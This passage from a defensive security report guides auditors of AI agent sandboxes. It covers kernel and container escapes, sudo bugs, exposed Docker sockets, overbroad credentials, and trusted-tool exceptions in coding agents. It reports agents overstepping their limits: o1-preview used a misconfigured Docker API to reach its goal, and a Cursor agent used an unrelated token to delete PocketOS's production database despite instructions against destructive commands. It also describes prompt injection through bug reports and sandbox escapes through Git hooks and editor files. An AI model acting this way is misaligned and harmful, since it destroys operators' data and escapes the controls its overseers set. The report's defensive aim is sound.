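The best known of them is CVE-2026-31431, nicknamed Copy Fail. The security company Theori traced it to three kernel changes that were each reasonable: a cryptographic component added in 2011, an extension of AF_ALG in 2015 and a speed improvement in 2017. Together they let an ordinary user alter the kernel's in-memory copy of files the user was only allowed to read, and so become root. The exploit worked reliably on almost every Linux distribution released since 2017 and could break out of a container, according to Help Net Security's *Nine-year-old Linux kernel flaw enables reliable local privilege escalation (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026). The 2017 change made earlier code dangerous without anyone editing that code, as did the licence that Tymshare's staff gave their compiler.

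According to University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026), the kernel's security team received a report of the flaw on 23 March, developers committed a patch on 1 April, and the public learned of the flaw on 29 April. A working exploit was public within a day. Distributions still had to deliver the patch to their users, and Help Net Security noted that users of Red Hat's main distribution were still waiting for it on 4 May.

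In the meantime, administrators could use a seccomp filter to refuse requests for AF_ALG, or stop the kernel from loading the affected module. A sandbox that already had such a filter would have been safe from Copy Fail before anyone knew of the flaw. The best practical argument for removing unused interfaces is that it protects against flaws nobody has found yet.

Removing AF_ALG from Linux altogether is harder. The kernel developer who proposed deprecating it complained that the interface takes far more effort than its few users justify (Biggers, 2026, *Document the Deprecation of AF_ALG*). But most distributions could not switch it off, mainly because iwd, a program that manages Wi-Fi connections, depends on it. Kamran (2026) replied that some programs use AF_ALG to keep encryption keys out of their own memory and would have no equivalent on Linux if it were removed.

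Anyone who runs such a program needs an answer to Kamran's objection, but it hardly applies to a typical agent sandbox, which has no Wi-Fi to manage and probably no program that stores keys this way. Developers have limited AF_ALG to software algorithms because drivers for encryption hardware are often buggy, and according to a later version of the Linux kernel documentation, the interface "no longer fulfills its original purpose". The documentation also suggests using SELinux to reserve the interface for trusted programs, which would greatly reduce the exposure but create a trusted-tool exception that somebody has to review.

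### Unused features that programs can still reach

Other flaws of 2026 were in parts of Linux that few people use. The University of Wisconsin–Madison lists nine entries dated between May and July, all with a public demonstration and a patch. Two involve RxRPC, a protocol used mainly by the AFS network file system, and another involves RDS, a protocol for server clusters.

*CVE-2026-64531* (Gayathri G, August 2026) describes a 13-year-old flaw in Open vSwitch, which connects virtual machines through a simulated network switch. A local user could exploit it to become root even if nobody had set up a switch and the program that manages switches was not running. This is possible because distributions often include hundreds of kernel modules, and the kernel may load one when a program first tries to use it. A list of currently loaded modules will therefore omit some that the agent can cause to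 load later.

Only two of the nine entries on the university's list are marked as actively exploited. One is Copy Fail, in the deprecated AF_ALG interface. The other is a flaw in epoll, a part of the kernel that almost every server needs and that busy servers use to watch many connections at once. An auditor could have blocked AF_ALG with little disruption, but blocking epoll would stop much ordinary software from working.

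### Rarely used options in sudo

The program sudo lets chosen users run chosen commands as root, according to a file of rules. Many organisations use it to enforce least privilege. The research unit of the security company Stratascale (2025) examined sudo's less common options and found two flaws.

The first, CVE-2025-32462, was in sudo's host option, which administrators were supposed to use only to see which privileges a user had on another computer. A bug also let people use the option when running a command, according to the sudo maintainer's advisory, *CVE-2025-32462* (Miller, 2025). A user could then run commands on one computer with the privileges that the rules gave them on another. The danger was greatest where many computers shared one rules file, as Red Hat's *CVE-2025-32462* explains. The bug went unnoticed for over 12 years.

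Shared rules files are common because they save work. Suppose a company had copied its standard file into an agent's sandbox, and one line gave the agent's account full control of a test server. That line should have had no effect in the sandbox, so an auditor might reasonably have ignored it, but the flaw could have let the agent use it to become root in the sandbox. The company could have prevented this, even without knowing about the bug, by deleting the rules for other machines.

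The second flaw was more serious because it could let someone with no entry in the rules file become root. Sudo's chroot option lets a user run a command with a different directory as the top of the file system, if the rules permit it. In version 1.9.14, sudo began using that directory while it was still deciding whether to permit the command. Miller (2025), in *CVE-2025-32463*, reports that version 1.9.17p1 reversed the change and deprecated the option. A later version will remove the option because it is error-prone and few people seem to use it.

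The host bug had been in sudo since version 1.8.8, while a recent change to an existing option introduced the chroot bug. A computer still running version 1.9.13 therefore had only the host bug. An agent that never needs to become root doesn't need sudo, and a sandbox without sudo had neither bug.

### Docker's control interface and the o1-preview test

Some escapes require no software flaw. Docker has a background service that starts and stops containers, and it normally runs as root. Programs send it instructions through a control socket (a connection point on the same machine) or through an API over the network. According to Docker's documentation, membership of the group allowed to use the socket grants root-level privileges. Anyone who can instruct the service can have it start a container with access to the host's files.

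Teams sometimes expose the socket inside a container so that a build or monitoring tool can manage other containers. The tool may need that power, but every other program that can open the socket gets it too, including an agent added to the container later. There is no flaw to patch, so somebody has to remove the socket or put a component in front of it that accepts only a few harmless requests.

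OpenAI reported the first well-known case of an agent using such an interface. Its *o1 System Card* (2024) describes security exercises in which the model o1-preview had to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a deliberately weak program. In one exercise, the container with the target program failed to start because of a bug in the test environment. The model scanned the network to find the cause and discovered Docker's API on the virtual machine that hosted the test. A misconfiguration had left the API reachable.

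The model used the API to list the containers and briefly tried to repair the broken one. It then started a new copy of that container with a changed start-up command and read the hidden text from the copy's logs. This completed the exercise without attacking the target program.

OpenAI judged the behaviour harmless and comparable to ordinary system administration. It also observed that o1-preview had gained more access when its original goal proved impossible, then used it to reach the goal in an unexpected way. Both descriptions are accurate. Unlike the agents that used a kernel flaw on 19 July 2026, o1-preview needed only an interface that accepted its requests.

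The system card does not explain who left the API open or whether it had once served another purpose. The case is therefore evidence about what an agent does with unintended access, but only weak evidence about inherited access. Because the API was reachable from where the agent ran, an auditor who ran a harmless connection test from inside the sandbox would have found it before the exercise began.

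### Escapes through the current mechanism

Removing old interfaces would not have prevented the flaws in runc, the program that Docker, Kubernetes and many similar systems use to start containers. In 2019, a program running as root in a container could exploit CVE-2019-5736 to overwrite runc on the host and gain root there, according to GCVE. Most container systems needed runc, so they had no obsolete feature to switch off.

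The response to the 2019 runc flaw contributed to a later one. Runc maintainer Aleksa Sarai worked on a new system call that restricts how programs open files when an attacker might control the path, and runc later switched to it. In *Another runc container breakout*, an article for the Linux news site LWN, Brockmeier (2024) quotes Sarai's admission that this switch caused one of the leaks behind CVE-2024-21626. Runc had left open a reference to a directory on the host, which a container could use to reach the host's files. The 2019 flaw affected versions up to 1.0-rc6, and the later one affected versions 1.0.0-rc93 to 1.1.11, so no version had both.

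Three more flaws became public in November 2025. They let containers bypass runc's limits on writing to certain kernel settings, according to CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes. Two alternatives to runc, youki and crun, were understood to have similar flaws, so switching to either would not have been a reliable fix.

If a component has to stay, the auditor can check that it is up to date and limit what an attacker would gain by escaping. Besides patching, CNCF recommends using a user namespace that does not include the host's root account, and running programs in the container as an ordinary user. *Runtimes And the Curse of the Privileged Container* argued for this kind of user namespace in 2019.

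In February 2024, Brockmeier wrote that there had been no reports of widespread exploitation of container flaws. He could not tell whether this was due to careful maintenance, extra protections or the difficulty of the attacks. CISA listed CVE-2022-0185 six months later, so the earlier lack of reports is now less reassuring.

### Is older code more dangerous?

A collection of escapes through old interfaces can't show whether age causes the danger, because whoever made the collection was looking for old interfaces. Counting the flaws in old and new code in the same system is more informative.

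*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) compared the age of the code in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, with the age of its flaws over seven and a half years and fifteen versions. By the end, 61% of the lines of code predated the first version studied and had not changed since. Of the flaws reported during that period, 62% had been present in that first version. Old code therefore had almost exactly its share of the flaws, even though people had been able to examine it for the whole period and some of the newer code was only months old.

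They also found that reports of foundational flaws slowly became less frequent, and that the median foundational flaw survived for at least 2.6 years after the study began. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD analysis to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox browser. Both projects became more secure with time, although today's developers did not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

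Google has put a number on the benefit of age. In *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), Vander Stoep and Rebert examined errors in how programs use memory, a common source of serious flaws. They estimated that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer such flaws per line than new code. The lower figure uses flaw lifetimes from an academic study, and the higher one uses lifetimes that Google observed in Android and its browser, Chromium. They describe the decline as exponential, so if new code has density D, then after t years:

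density = D × 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the time the density takes to halve. A 3.4-fold fall in five years gives h = 5 / log₂ 3.4, or about 2.8 years, and a 7.4-fold fall gives about 1.7 years. After 15 years, the density would be between 1/39 and 1/405 of its starting value. If this decline held everywhere, the oldest interfaces would be among the safest parts of a sandbox.

Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) provide contrary evidence in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, a study of the time between a program's release and the discovery of its first few security flaws. New software often had an initial quiet period, which they called the honeymoon, and its length depended mainly on how familiar attackers were with the system. Reusing code from earlier versions increased both the number of flaws found and the speed of discovery. As Schneier on Security's *Security Vulnerabilities of Legacy Code* summarises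 it, attackers are more likely to find flaws in older, more familiar code.

These results are compatible because they measure different things. The density of flaws falls as people find them and developers fix them, while the honeymoon depends on how soon attackers find the ones that remain. Both processes may run at different speeds in a feature that hardly anyone uses. A mistake in a popular function may cause crashes and complaints within weeks, whereas the bug in sudo's host option lasted 12 years. Google's estimate also covers only memory errors in code that its developers actively maintain, so it excludes logic errors such as Copy Fail.

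The age of an interface can also differ greatly from the age of its code. AF_ALG was 16 years old when Copy Fail became public, but the last of the three changes behind the flaw was nine years old. The chroot flaw came from a recent change to sudo, and CVE-2022-0185 was in a function that connected a new interface to old file systems. By contrast, VENOM and the control-groups flaw had existed for over a decade. An auditor usually sees only that an interface is old, and can't assume that the code behind it has had as long to improve.

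AI tools have changed the evidence for both views. An obscure protocol with no known flaw after 20 years may have looked safe only because few people had examined it. Biggers reported that language models had sped up the discovery of flaws in AF_ALG. Clark and colleagues found that an attacker's familiarity with a system was very important, and attackers can now gain it with much less effort.

The same tools could eventually make old code safer, since each fix leaves one less flaw. But somebody has to write the fixes, and Linux developers have preferred to delete some features instead. LWN's *Kernel code removals driven by LLM-created security reports* describes proposals to remove old network drivers, amateur radio protocols and support for ISDN, a digital telephone technology. According to the kernel developer Leemhuis, many of these were removed in Linux 7.1, though the developers might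 restore a feature if people who still use it speak up. Privacy Guides' *Linux Removes Support for Legacy AppleTalk Protocol in Response to AI Patches* (2026) reports that the developers later removed AppleTalk, Apple's old networking protocol.

Some of the removed features may not have been dangerous. Privacy Guides notes that inexperienced people also use AI to produce bogus bug reports and patches, and maintainers removed features in large part to avoid having to read them. Auditors still have good reason to keep agents away from a feature if its maintainers no longer want to deal with reports about it.

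A sandbox benefits from these fixes and deletions only when its operators update the kernel. If they keep an old version for compatibility, AI discovery of flaws makes the sandbox less safe, because attackers can learn about published flaws that the operators haven't patched. An interface's age matters mostly as a reason to ask whether the agent needs it and whether anyone still maintains it.

### Interfaces to look for

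The auditor should check the control socket first, because an agent can use it without exploiting any flaw. After that, the auditor should focus on interfaces that have high privileges on the host but no clear use in the agent's task.

| Interface | Why it may still be there | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Docker's control socket or network API | A build or monitoring tool once needed it | Whether the agent's account can connect to it, including through another tool |
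| Docker's "privileged" option and the account mapping | An earlier job needed hardware access, or nobody changed the default | Which restrictions are off, and whether root in the container is root on the host |
| User namespaces created inside the sandbox | Browsers and build tools use them for their own protection | Whether the agent can create one, and which programs would fail without them |
| First-generation control groups | Older container software relied on them | Whether the host still offers them, and whether the container can change their settings |
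| AF_ALG, RxRPC, RDS, Open vSwitch and similar modules | The distribution includes them for everyone | Whether the kernel would load them on request, even if they are not loaded now |
| Simulated devices in a virtual machine | Guest systems expect them, or they are defaults | What the machine detects from inside, compared with its settings |
| Sudo and its rules file | Somebody copied a standard image | Whether the agent needs sudo, and whether the file has rules for other machines |

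## Shared, borrowed and leftover credentials

Blocking an unused interface does little good if the agent holds a valid key to the service behind it. The service treats whoever presents a credential as its rightful owner, so the agent doesn't need to exploit a software flaw. In the cases below, the systems accepted the credentials as they had been set up to do, but the credentials carried far more authority than the job required and often belonged to someone else.

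### Three ways to hold someone else's authority

The simplest arrangement is to run the agent as its user, with all the access that person has gained over the years. The company's logs then show the user's name whether the user or the agent acted. *Your agents are using your credentials, and that is the problem*, an article by the AI software vendor DataRobot, suggests looking for automated processes that use a person's API keys and for audit logs that don't distinguish the agent's actions from the person's.

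In the second arrangement, several agents share one service account. If one agent reads invoices, another sends email and a third restarts servers, the account needs all three privileges, so the invoice agent can also restart servers. The account's log won't show which agent restarted a server, and disabling the account stops all three agents. A shared credential for a package service played a part in the OpenAI incident of July 2026.

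Tool servers can cause the same problem. Many agents connect to their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to *AI Identity* (2026), an agent that signs in to an MCP server gains access to every tool on it, with no separate check for each tool. Each tool may keep its own log, so no single record links a user's request to the actions that followed.

The third way is for the agent to find a key that somebody left in a file. The service can't detect that nobody gave it to the agent, and its log will lead to whoever created the key, perhaps years earlier. Such keys can stay valid long after they become public. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) cites an OWASP list on the identities of machines and software, which reports that 70% of the credentials leaked on GitHub in 2022 still worked in 2025. Owners have even less reason to replace a key that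 sits in a private folder.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted PocketOS's live production database, which customers relied on, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder described the event within two days (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

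The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, or unit of storage, at the hosting company Railway. It found the API token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services, but the token also allowed every other operation in Railway's API, including deleting volumes. In nine seconds, a single call deleted the production volume and the backups stored with it.

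Crane published the agent's explanation, in which it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what led to the action. More importantly, Crane says the agent already had written instructions against destructive commands. Such instructions may change what a model tends to do, but they don't remove its privileges.

Railway's reply confirms most of this (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The token was long-lived and "account scoped", the broadest type Railway offers. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree on whether PocketOS could have used a narrower one. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a single workspace or project, which customers can restrict further to one environment, but admits that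 the token creation process did not make the choice obvious.

They can be reconciled if, as the security company Mondoo says, customers could limit a token by environment but not by operation. In that case, a narrower token would have protected PocketOS's other projects but perhaps not this database. Managing the domains of live services presumably required access to production, and a token with that access could still have deleted the production volume.

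An old interface made the damage worse. Railway kept volumes deleted from its dashboard for 48 hours in case the user changed their mind. The API path the agent used, which Abdelwahab calls a "legacy endpoint", deleted volumes immediately. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee openly explained this difference to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April.

Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. It also recovered PocketOS's data. Crane did not know this when writing that the latest usable backup was three months old. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, and Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

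A privilege record for this token would have listed its purpose as "manage domains", which sounds harmless. The auditor would have found the danger only by checking which operations Railway allowed with that type of token.

### Amazon's Kiro outage

The most disputed case of an agent with borrowed authority comes from Amazon. In *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported for the *Financial Times* that one system used by the cloud division's customers was interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding tool, to make certain changes. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, Kiro decided to delete and recreate the system. The *Financial Times* relied on four people familiar with the matter.

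Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It argued that the misconfigured role could have led to the same interruption through any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon has since required peer review for production access.

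The *Financial Times* also reported a second outage involving Amazon's AI tools. In its published reply, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected its cloud division "entirely false". The Decoder reports a narrower denial, that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Neither statement rules out an incident elsewhere in the company.

The two sides' accounts of the December event differ mostly in emphasis. Amazon does not deny that Kiro was involved, but called its involvement a coincidence. Amazon is right that the role would have let a person or a script do the same damage. But an engineer with that role might well have hesitated before deleting a live system, so the choice of tool probably still mattered. Amazon's explanation is easier for an auditor to act on, because a role can be narrowed before anything goes wrong.

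Amazon says the role was misconfigured but has not explained how that happened. The role may have been left over from earlier work, or someone may have set it wrongly that week. The case shows what an agent can do with excess authority, whether or not that authority was old.

### Microsoft's old test application

Human attackers had already shown how much access a leftover account can give. In late November 2023, Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, began trying common passwords on a limited number of Microsoft accounts. One password worked on an old account in a test tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud. The account lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

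According to Microsoft (2024), the attackers then used the test account to find an old test application with elevated access to the company's corporate environment. The application used OAuth, a standard that lets applications reach data under permissions someone has granted them. The attackers used it to give their own applications access to corporate mailboxes. They read the email of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff before Microsoft detected them on 12 January 2024.

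In its first statement, Microsoft (2024) stressed that no vulnerability in its products had caused the attack. The application had used permissions it really held, so there was nothing to patch. Splunk's *Hunting M365 Invaders* notes that the exact permissions are unclear, though they probably predated the attack.

Microsoft added that if the same team set up that tenant today, mandatory policy would ensure it had multifactor authentication. Microsoft had evidently not applied this newer rule to the older tenant. It does not say whether anyone decided to exempt the tenant, so the access was inherited but may not have been grandfathered. The company promised to apply its current standards to its legacy systems immediately, even where this disrupted existing work.

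It took a skilled intelligence service to find and use that application, but an agent working in a test environment could come across a similar one while looking for a way to finish its task. Auditors therefore can't assume an identity is harmless just because its name includes "test".

### GitHub's read-only default

Many agents now run under a grandfathered default on GitHub. Every GitHub workflow receives a temporary token for its repository. At first, this token could read and change almost everything there. In April 2021, GitHub let administrators choose a narrower default but kept read and write access for anyone who didn't choose it (GitHub, 2021). The broad default led to much of the excess permissions that Koishybayev and colleagues measured in 2022.

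In February 2023, GitHub (2023) called the old default "too permissive" and changed it to read-only for new enterprises, new organisations outside an enterprise, and new repositories in personal accounts. Existing enterprises, organisations and repositories kept their settings. New organisations within an enterprise inherit the enterprise's setting, and new repositories in an organisation inherit the organisation's.

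As a result, the exemption can spread to new repositories. If a company created its organisation in 2020 and never changed the setting, a repository it creates in December 2026 will still give its workflows write access. By contrast, the permissions Android users had granted before 2015 covered a group that could only shrink.

The old default applies until somebody changes the setting. The notice *Important Update* announced such a change for one group's workflows, which until then had every kind of read and write access. GitHub's *Securing Git* reports that, because of such settings, a significant number of workflows still have full write access they don't need. It also warns that changing the setting may break workflows that depend on that access.

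The old default is riskier for agents than it was for fixed scripts. Many agents now review code and sort bug reports inside these workflows, reading text from strangers while holding elevated permissions (*GitInject*, 2026). An agent that summarises bug reports only needs to read them, but the old default also lets it change the code, and a stranger could write a report telling the agent to change it. The token's short life gives little protection because the agent can do the damage during the run.

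Whatever the default, a workflow's own file can narrow the token's permissions, and GitHub gives a read-only token to workflows started by a pull request (a proposed change to the code) from a public copy of the repository. The auditor should read the default under "Workflow permissions" in the organisation's and repository's settings, then check whether each workflow file sets its own permissions.

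Teams also store other keys in workflows as "secrets", for example to sign in to a cloud service. Making the token read-only does not limit a cloud key that the same workflow can read. In March 2026, GitHub (2026) acknowledged that these secrets apply to a whole repository or organisation and "flow broadly by default" when workflows reuse one another. It announced plans to let teams tie a secret to a particular context.

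### OWASP's entry on inherited authority

On 9 December 2025, OWASP published a list of the ten most critical risks for agentic applications, with contributions from more than 100 experts (OWASP, 2025). The third entry is "Identity and Privilege Abuse" (ASI03). Sotiropoulos (2026), the list's co-leader, summarises it as "When an agent inherits more authority than it should have" in his slides, *Agentic Security*.

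Sotiropoulos says that agents often reuse credentials belonging to users or services. These may be in the agent's context, its memory or a tool's response, even though nobody meant the agent to pass them on. In the example on the slides, a coding assistant has a powerful GitHub token for managing repository settings. When the assistant hands a task to a less privileged agent, the token leaks to that agent. The second agent becomes a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler, when an attacker sends it a request and it uses the token to delete a private repository or make it public.

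The slides recommend tying each token to one workflow and rechecking authorisation as the agent works. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports OWASP's more detailed advice that systems should authorise each action afresh and grant permissions for only one task and a limited time.

There was little public evidence for this entry when the list appeared. The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), said that leaked credentials had let agents operate far beyond their intended scope. It named a real incident or attack for six of the ten risks, but not for this one. PocketOS provided a good example four months later.

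PocketOS differs somewhat from the example on the slides, where authority passes from one agent to another as they work. Crane's token was left over from an earlier job and had not passed between agents, so an auditor who looked only for leaks between agents would have missed it.

How to classify such a case also depends on what "granted" means. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, uses OWASP's second entry when an agent misuses a tool within its granted privileges, and the third when credentials or inherited privileges are abused. PocketOS belongs under the second entry if Railway granted everything its token allowed, but under the third if only Crane's purpose for the token counts. The registry allows both codes for one incident, which seems right here because the token was too broad and the agent also used it recklessly.

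### Checks for each kind of credential

Mondoo recommends identifying the most damaging action each token and service account allows. A token that could destroy a live database has too much access if its job is much more limited. This check would have caught the problem with Crane's token, and an auditor can do it from the provider's documentation without trying anything destructive.

| Credential | What to check | Warning sign |
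|---|---|---|
| A person's login | Everything the person can reach, including old groups and shared folders | Logs give the same name for the person and the agent |
| A shared service account | Which agents and programs use it, and what each one needs | Nobody can disable it for one agent alone |
| A key in a file | Who made it, for what job, and which operations the service accepts from it | It has no expiry date, or its file is unrelated to the agent's task |
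| An application's own permissions | Whether it can act without a signed-in user, and in which environments | It is a test application with access to production |
| A workflow token | The inherited default and the permissions in each workflow file | The organisation predates February 2023 and nobody has reviewed the setting |

Microsoft's advice after the 2024 attack helps reviewers decide where to begin. It told organisations to examine privileges more closely if they belong to an identity that is unknown, no longer in use or not fit for its purpose. It also singled out applications that act under their own permissions instead of a user's, because these may have too much access. Some can impersonate any user and, unless properly limited, may be able to open every mailbox in the organisation.

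The auditor should also test whether the logs can show who acted, for example by picking a recent action from a service's log and trying to trace it to an agent, a task and the person who asked for it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, ranks organisations by which questions they could answer during an incident. Those with only a list of identities know which credentials exist, but not what those credentials can access or who owns them. Organisations that have linked each identity to an owner, a purpose and its actual permissions know all of this, but still can't tell whether the agent went beyond its purpose.

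### A person's identity or a separate one

The obvious remedy for the problems with borrowed credentials is to give each agent its own identity. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends an identity separate from those of the user, the service, the model and any parent agent that started it. Administrators can then give the agent fewer privileges than its user has and shut it off without locking the user out. They can also tell from the logs which actions were the agent's.

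However, there is a reasonable case for running the agent under the user's identity. Every service already enforces that user's permissions, so the agent can't exceed them. A separate identity can remove this protection when several people use the same agent. *ASI03*, a personal guide to OWASP's entry, gives a hypothetical example in which Sarah, a customer service manager, may only read customer records. She sends a request to an agent that runs under the credentials of Priya, a developer, and the agent carries it out with full power to change those records. The same would happen if the agent had its own account with Priya's privileges. If it had run as Sarah, the service would have refused any change.

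Separate identities also need managing. Companies already have 45 to 100 machine identities for every human one, according to the OWASP figures in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*. An agent's account that outlives its project becomes another leftover for somebody to find, like Microsoft's test application.

The best arrangement for an agent that serves several people is to use both identities and allow only what both permit. If A is the set of operations the agent may perform and P is the set its current user may perform, then:

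allowed operations = A ∩ P

If the agent may read and change customer records, and Sarah may read customer records and staff rotas, the agent can only read customer records when it acts for her. The log should record both names. An agent that works overnight with no user has no user permissions to limit it, so it needs its own identity with few permissions and a named owner. For an assistant that serves one person, a token from that person's account may be enough if it is short-lived and limited to chosen projects. Railway now offers tokens like this, which the user grants through a browser so that no long-lived key stays on disk.

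Many services can't yet apply such a rule. According to *AI Identity*, a service usually can't verify who delegated what to an agent that comes from another organisation. The standards are also young. NIST's February 2026 concept paper on agent identity only proposed a project to demonstrate how existing methods might work. Until services can check both identities, the runtime has to enforce the user's limits before each call, and the auditor has to test that it does.

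When one agent starts another, the simplest design passes on the parent's credentials, so a helper that only has to read one document can reach everything the parent can. *Agent-Native Applications* recommends giving the helper its own identity and only the tools and data its task requires. A fixed role can't fully achieve this, because the parent may decide the task while it is running. The runtime therefore has to set the helper's privileges when the helper starts, and should refuse any that the parent does not have.

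## Exceptions made for trusted tools

An agent whose own identity has narrow permissions can still gain wider access through the programs around it. Some tools don't work inside a sandbox, so the makers of coding agents provide trusted-tool exceptions for them. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor (the tool in the PocketOS case) have detailed public documentation of these exceptions. All three can run on a developer's own computer, where an exception often grants the developer's full access.

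Even without any exceptions, the sandbox may also cover less than an auditor expects. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and restricts only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. The security company NCC Group, which examined the same three products, notes that sandboxing varies between operating systems.

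### Commands approved in advance

Developers approve commands in advance so that the agent doesn't keep asking about the same harmless step. They often do this without writing a rule themselves. When a user adds a command to the allow list during a Codex session, Codex saves it to a file and skips the prompt in future runs, so a quick approval can stay in force for years. Codex may also propose a rule, which OpenAI advises users to review carefully before accepting.

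How much access a rule grants depends on the program it names. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so a rule approving one lets the agent do nearly everything the user can do. The interpreter is then the confused deputy, because the user trusted it by name but the agent supplies its instructions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python".

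Claude Code's users have made similar exceptions. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule approving shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have interpreter rules that allow nearly as much, but does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule.

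A rule can also allow more than its author intended. If Claude Code's sandbox blocks a command, the agent may retry it outside the sandbox, and a rule that approves the command also approves the retry. Claude Code suspends the broadest rules in auto mode, where a classifier (a separate AI model) reviews actions in place of the user. These rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode, so an auditor should read the saved rules as well as check the current mode.

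OpenAI's rules for its own staff are much narrower. Two examples that OpenAI (2026) published let Codex run commands outside the sandbox without asking, to view pull requests and to inspect resources in Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. Each rule includes a written justification. These commands only read, but they presumably use the engineer's own credentials, and the logs they open may contain customer data.

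### Programs run outside the sandbox

Some programs don't work inside a sandbox. Anthropic lists Docker as incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox. Most database clients also fail there because they try to connect directly, and sandboxed commands can reach the network only through a proxy that checks each destination. Users can exclude such programs from the sandbox, which removes its limits on their file and network access.

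Anthropic warns about excluding programs from the sandbox if they act on files in the project folder. Docker Compose, for example, starts containers described in a file that developers usually keep there. If Docker Compose is excluded, the agent can influence what happens on the host by editing that file. This gives the agent more control than Tymshare's customers had, because it can write the instructions the trusted program follows, while they could only tell the compiler which file to write.

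Claude Code compares the text of each command with the list of exclusions. If the agent chains commands, the whole line stays in the sandbox unless every command matches. This stops the agent from running an unapproved command outside the sandbox by attaching it to an approved one. But the text of a command does not show what a program will do with the files it opens.

An agent can also request an exception when a command fails. In Claude Code, it may ask to rerun the command outside the sandbox, using an option whose name begins with "dangerously". Depending on the mode, the user or a classifier decides whether to allow this, or the command runs unchecked. Cursor allows similar reruns after a classifier reviews them, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*. Users and administrators can turn off these retries in Claude Code, but excluded programs will still run outside the sandbox.

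Claude Code accepts sandbox exclusions from a project's settings file unless an administrator has made the sandbox compulsory, so a developer who downloads an old project may inherit exclusions from its previous maintainers. Even when the sandbox is compulsory, developers can add exclusions in their personal settings. The auditor therefore has to check the settings of the organisation, the developer and the project.

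### Sockets passed through to the host

Programs often use sockets to reach services on the same machine. If the sandbox allows access to a socket, the agent can get the service behind it to do anything that service does on request. The service acts with its own privileges and may be unable to tell the agent from the developer, which makes it a confused deputy. Anthropic gives Docker's control socket as an example in its warning.

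OpenAI's *Agent approvals &amp; security* explains that Codex's network proxy allows only the sockets someone has listed, with none listed by default, and that the setting for allowing all sockets has "dangerously" in its name. Claude Code on Linux blocks sockets only if an optional filter is installed, so a settings file with no socket exceptions doesn't show that sockets are blocked.

macOS has a comparable exception for Apple Events, the messages that one application uses to control another. Developers may allow them so that a tool can open a sign-in page in the browser. Anthropic warns that sandboxed commands can then start other applications outside the sandbox without asking the user. Another macOS setting lets commands connect to a test server on the developer's machine, but it also lets them connect to every other service that accepts local connections. If one of these is a debugger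 that requires no password, the agent could use it to act outside the sandbox.

### Project files that a trusted program later acts on

A coding agent has to write to the project folder to change code. Git, the program that tracks changes to code, and the developer's code editor use the same folder with the developer's full access. Git can run small scripts called hooks at certain moments, and the editor loads settings from the folder. If the agent can change those files, Git or the editor may carry out the agent's instructions as if the developer had written them. This exception can exist without a written rule, so an auditor who only reads rule files won't find it.

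In December 2025, The Hacker News reported that the security researcher Ari Marzouk had found over 30 flaws in AI code editors and assistants, which were collectively named IDEsaster. Every tool tested was vulnerable, and 24 of the flaws received CVE identifiers. Marzouk said the makers had considered the editors' features "inherently safe because they’ve been there for years". Those features had been reasonable while a person operated the editor, but adding an agent changed who could use them.

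*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, Pillar Security, July 2026) reported that agents in Cursor, Codex and two Google products could get past their limits. They almost always did so by writing something that a trusted component outside the sandbox would later use. Vendors released patches, but Google downgraded the two reports about its products, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Anthropic had responded to the IDEsaster findings about Claude Code with a security warning.

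Vendors now also protect particular files inside the project folder, though some of these protections may be older than the research. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to Git's hooks and settings, to the files a shell runs when it starts, and to the project settings of popular code editors. Users can't exempt one of these files without turning off file isolation altogether. Cursor protects a similar set. Codex makes Git's folder and its own settings read-only, but OpenAI's list does not include editor settings. In the code editor Zed, the agent isn't allowed to ask for write access to Git's folder.

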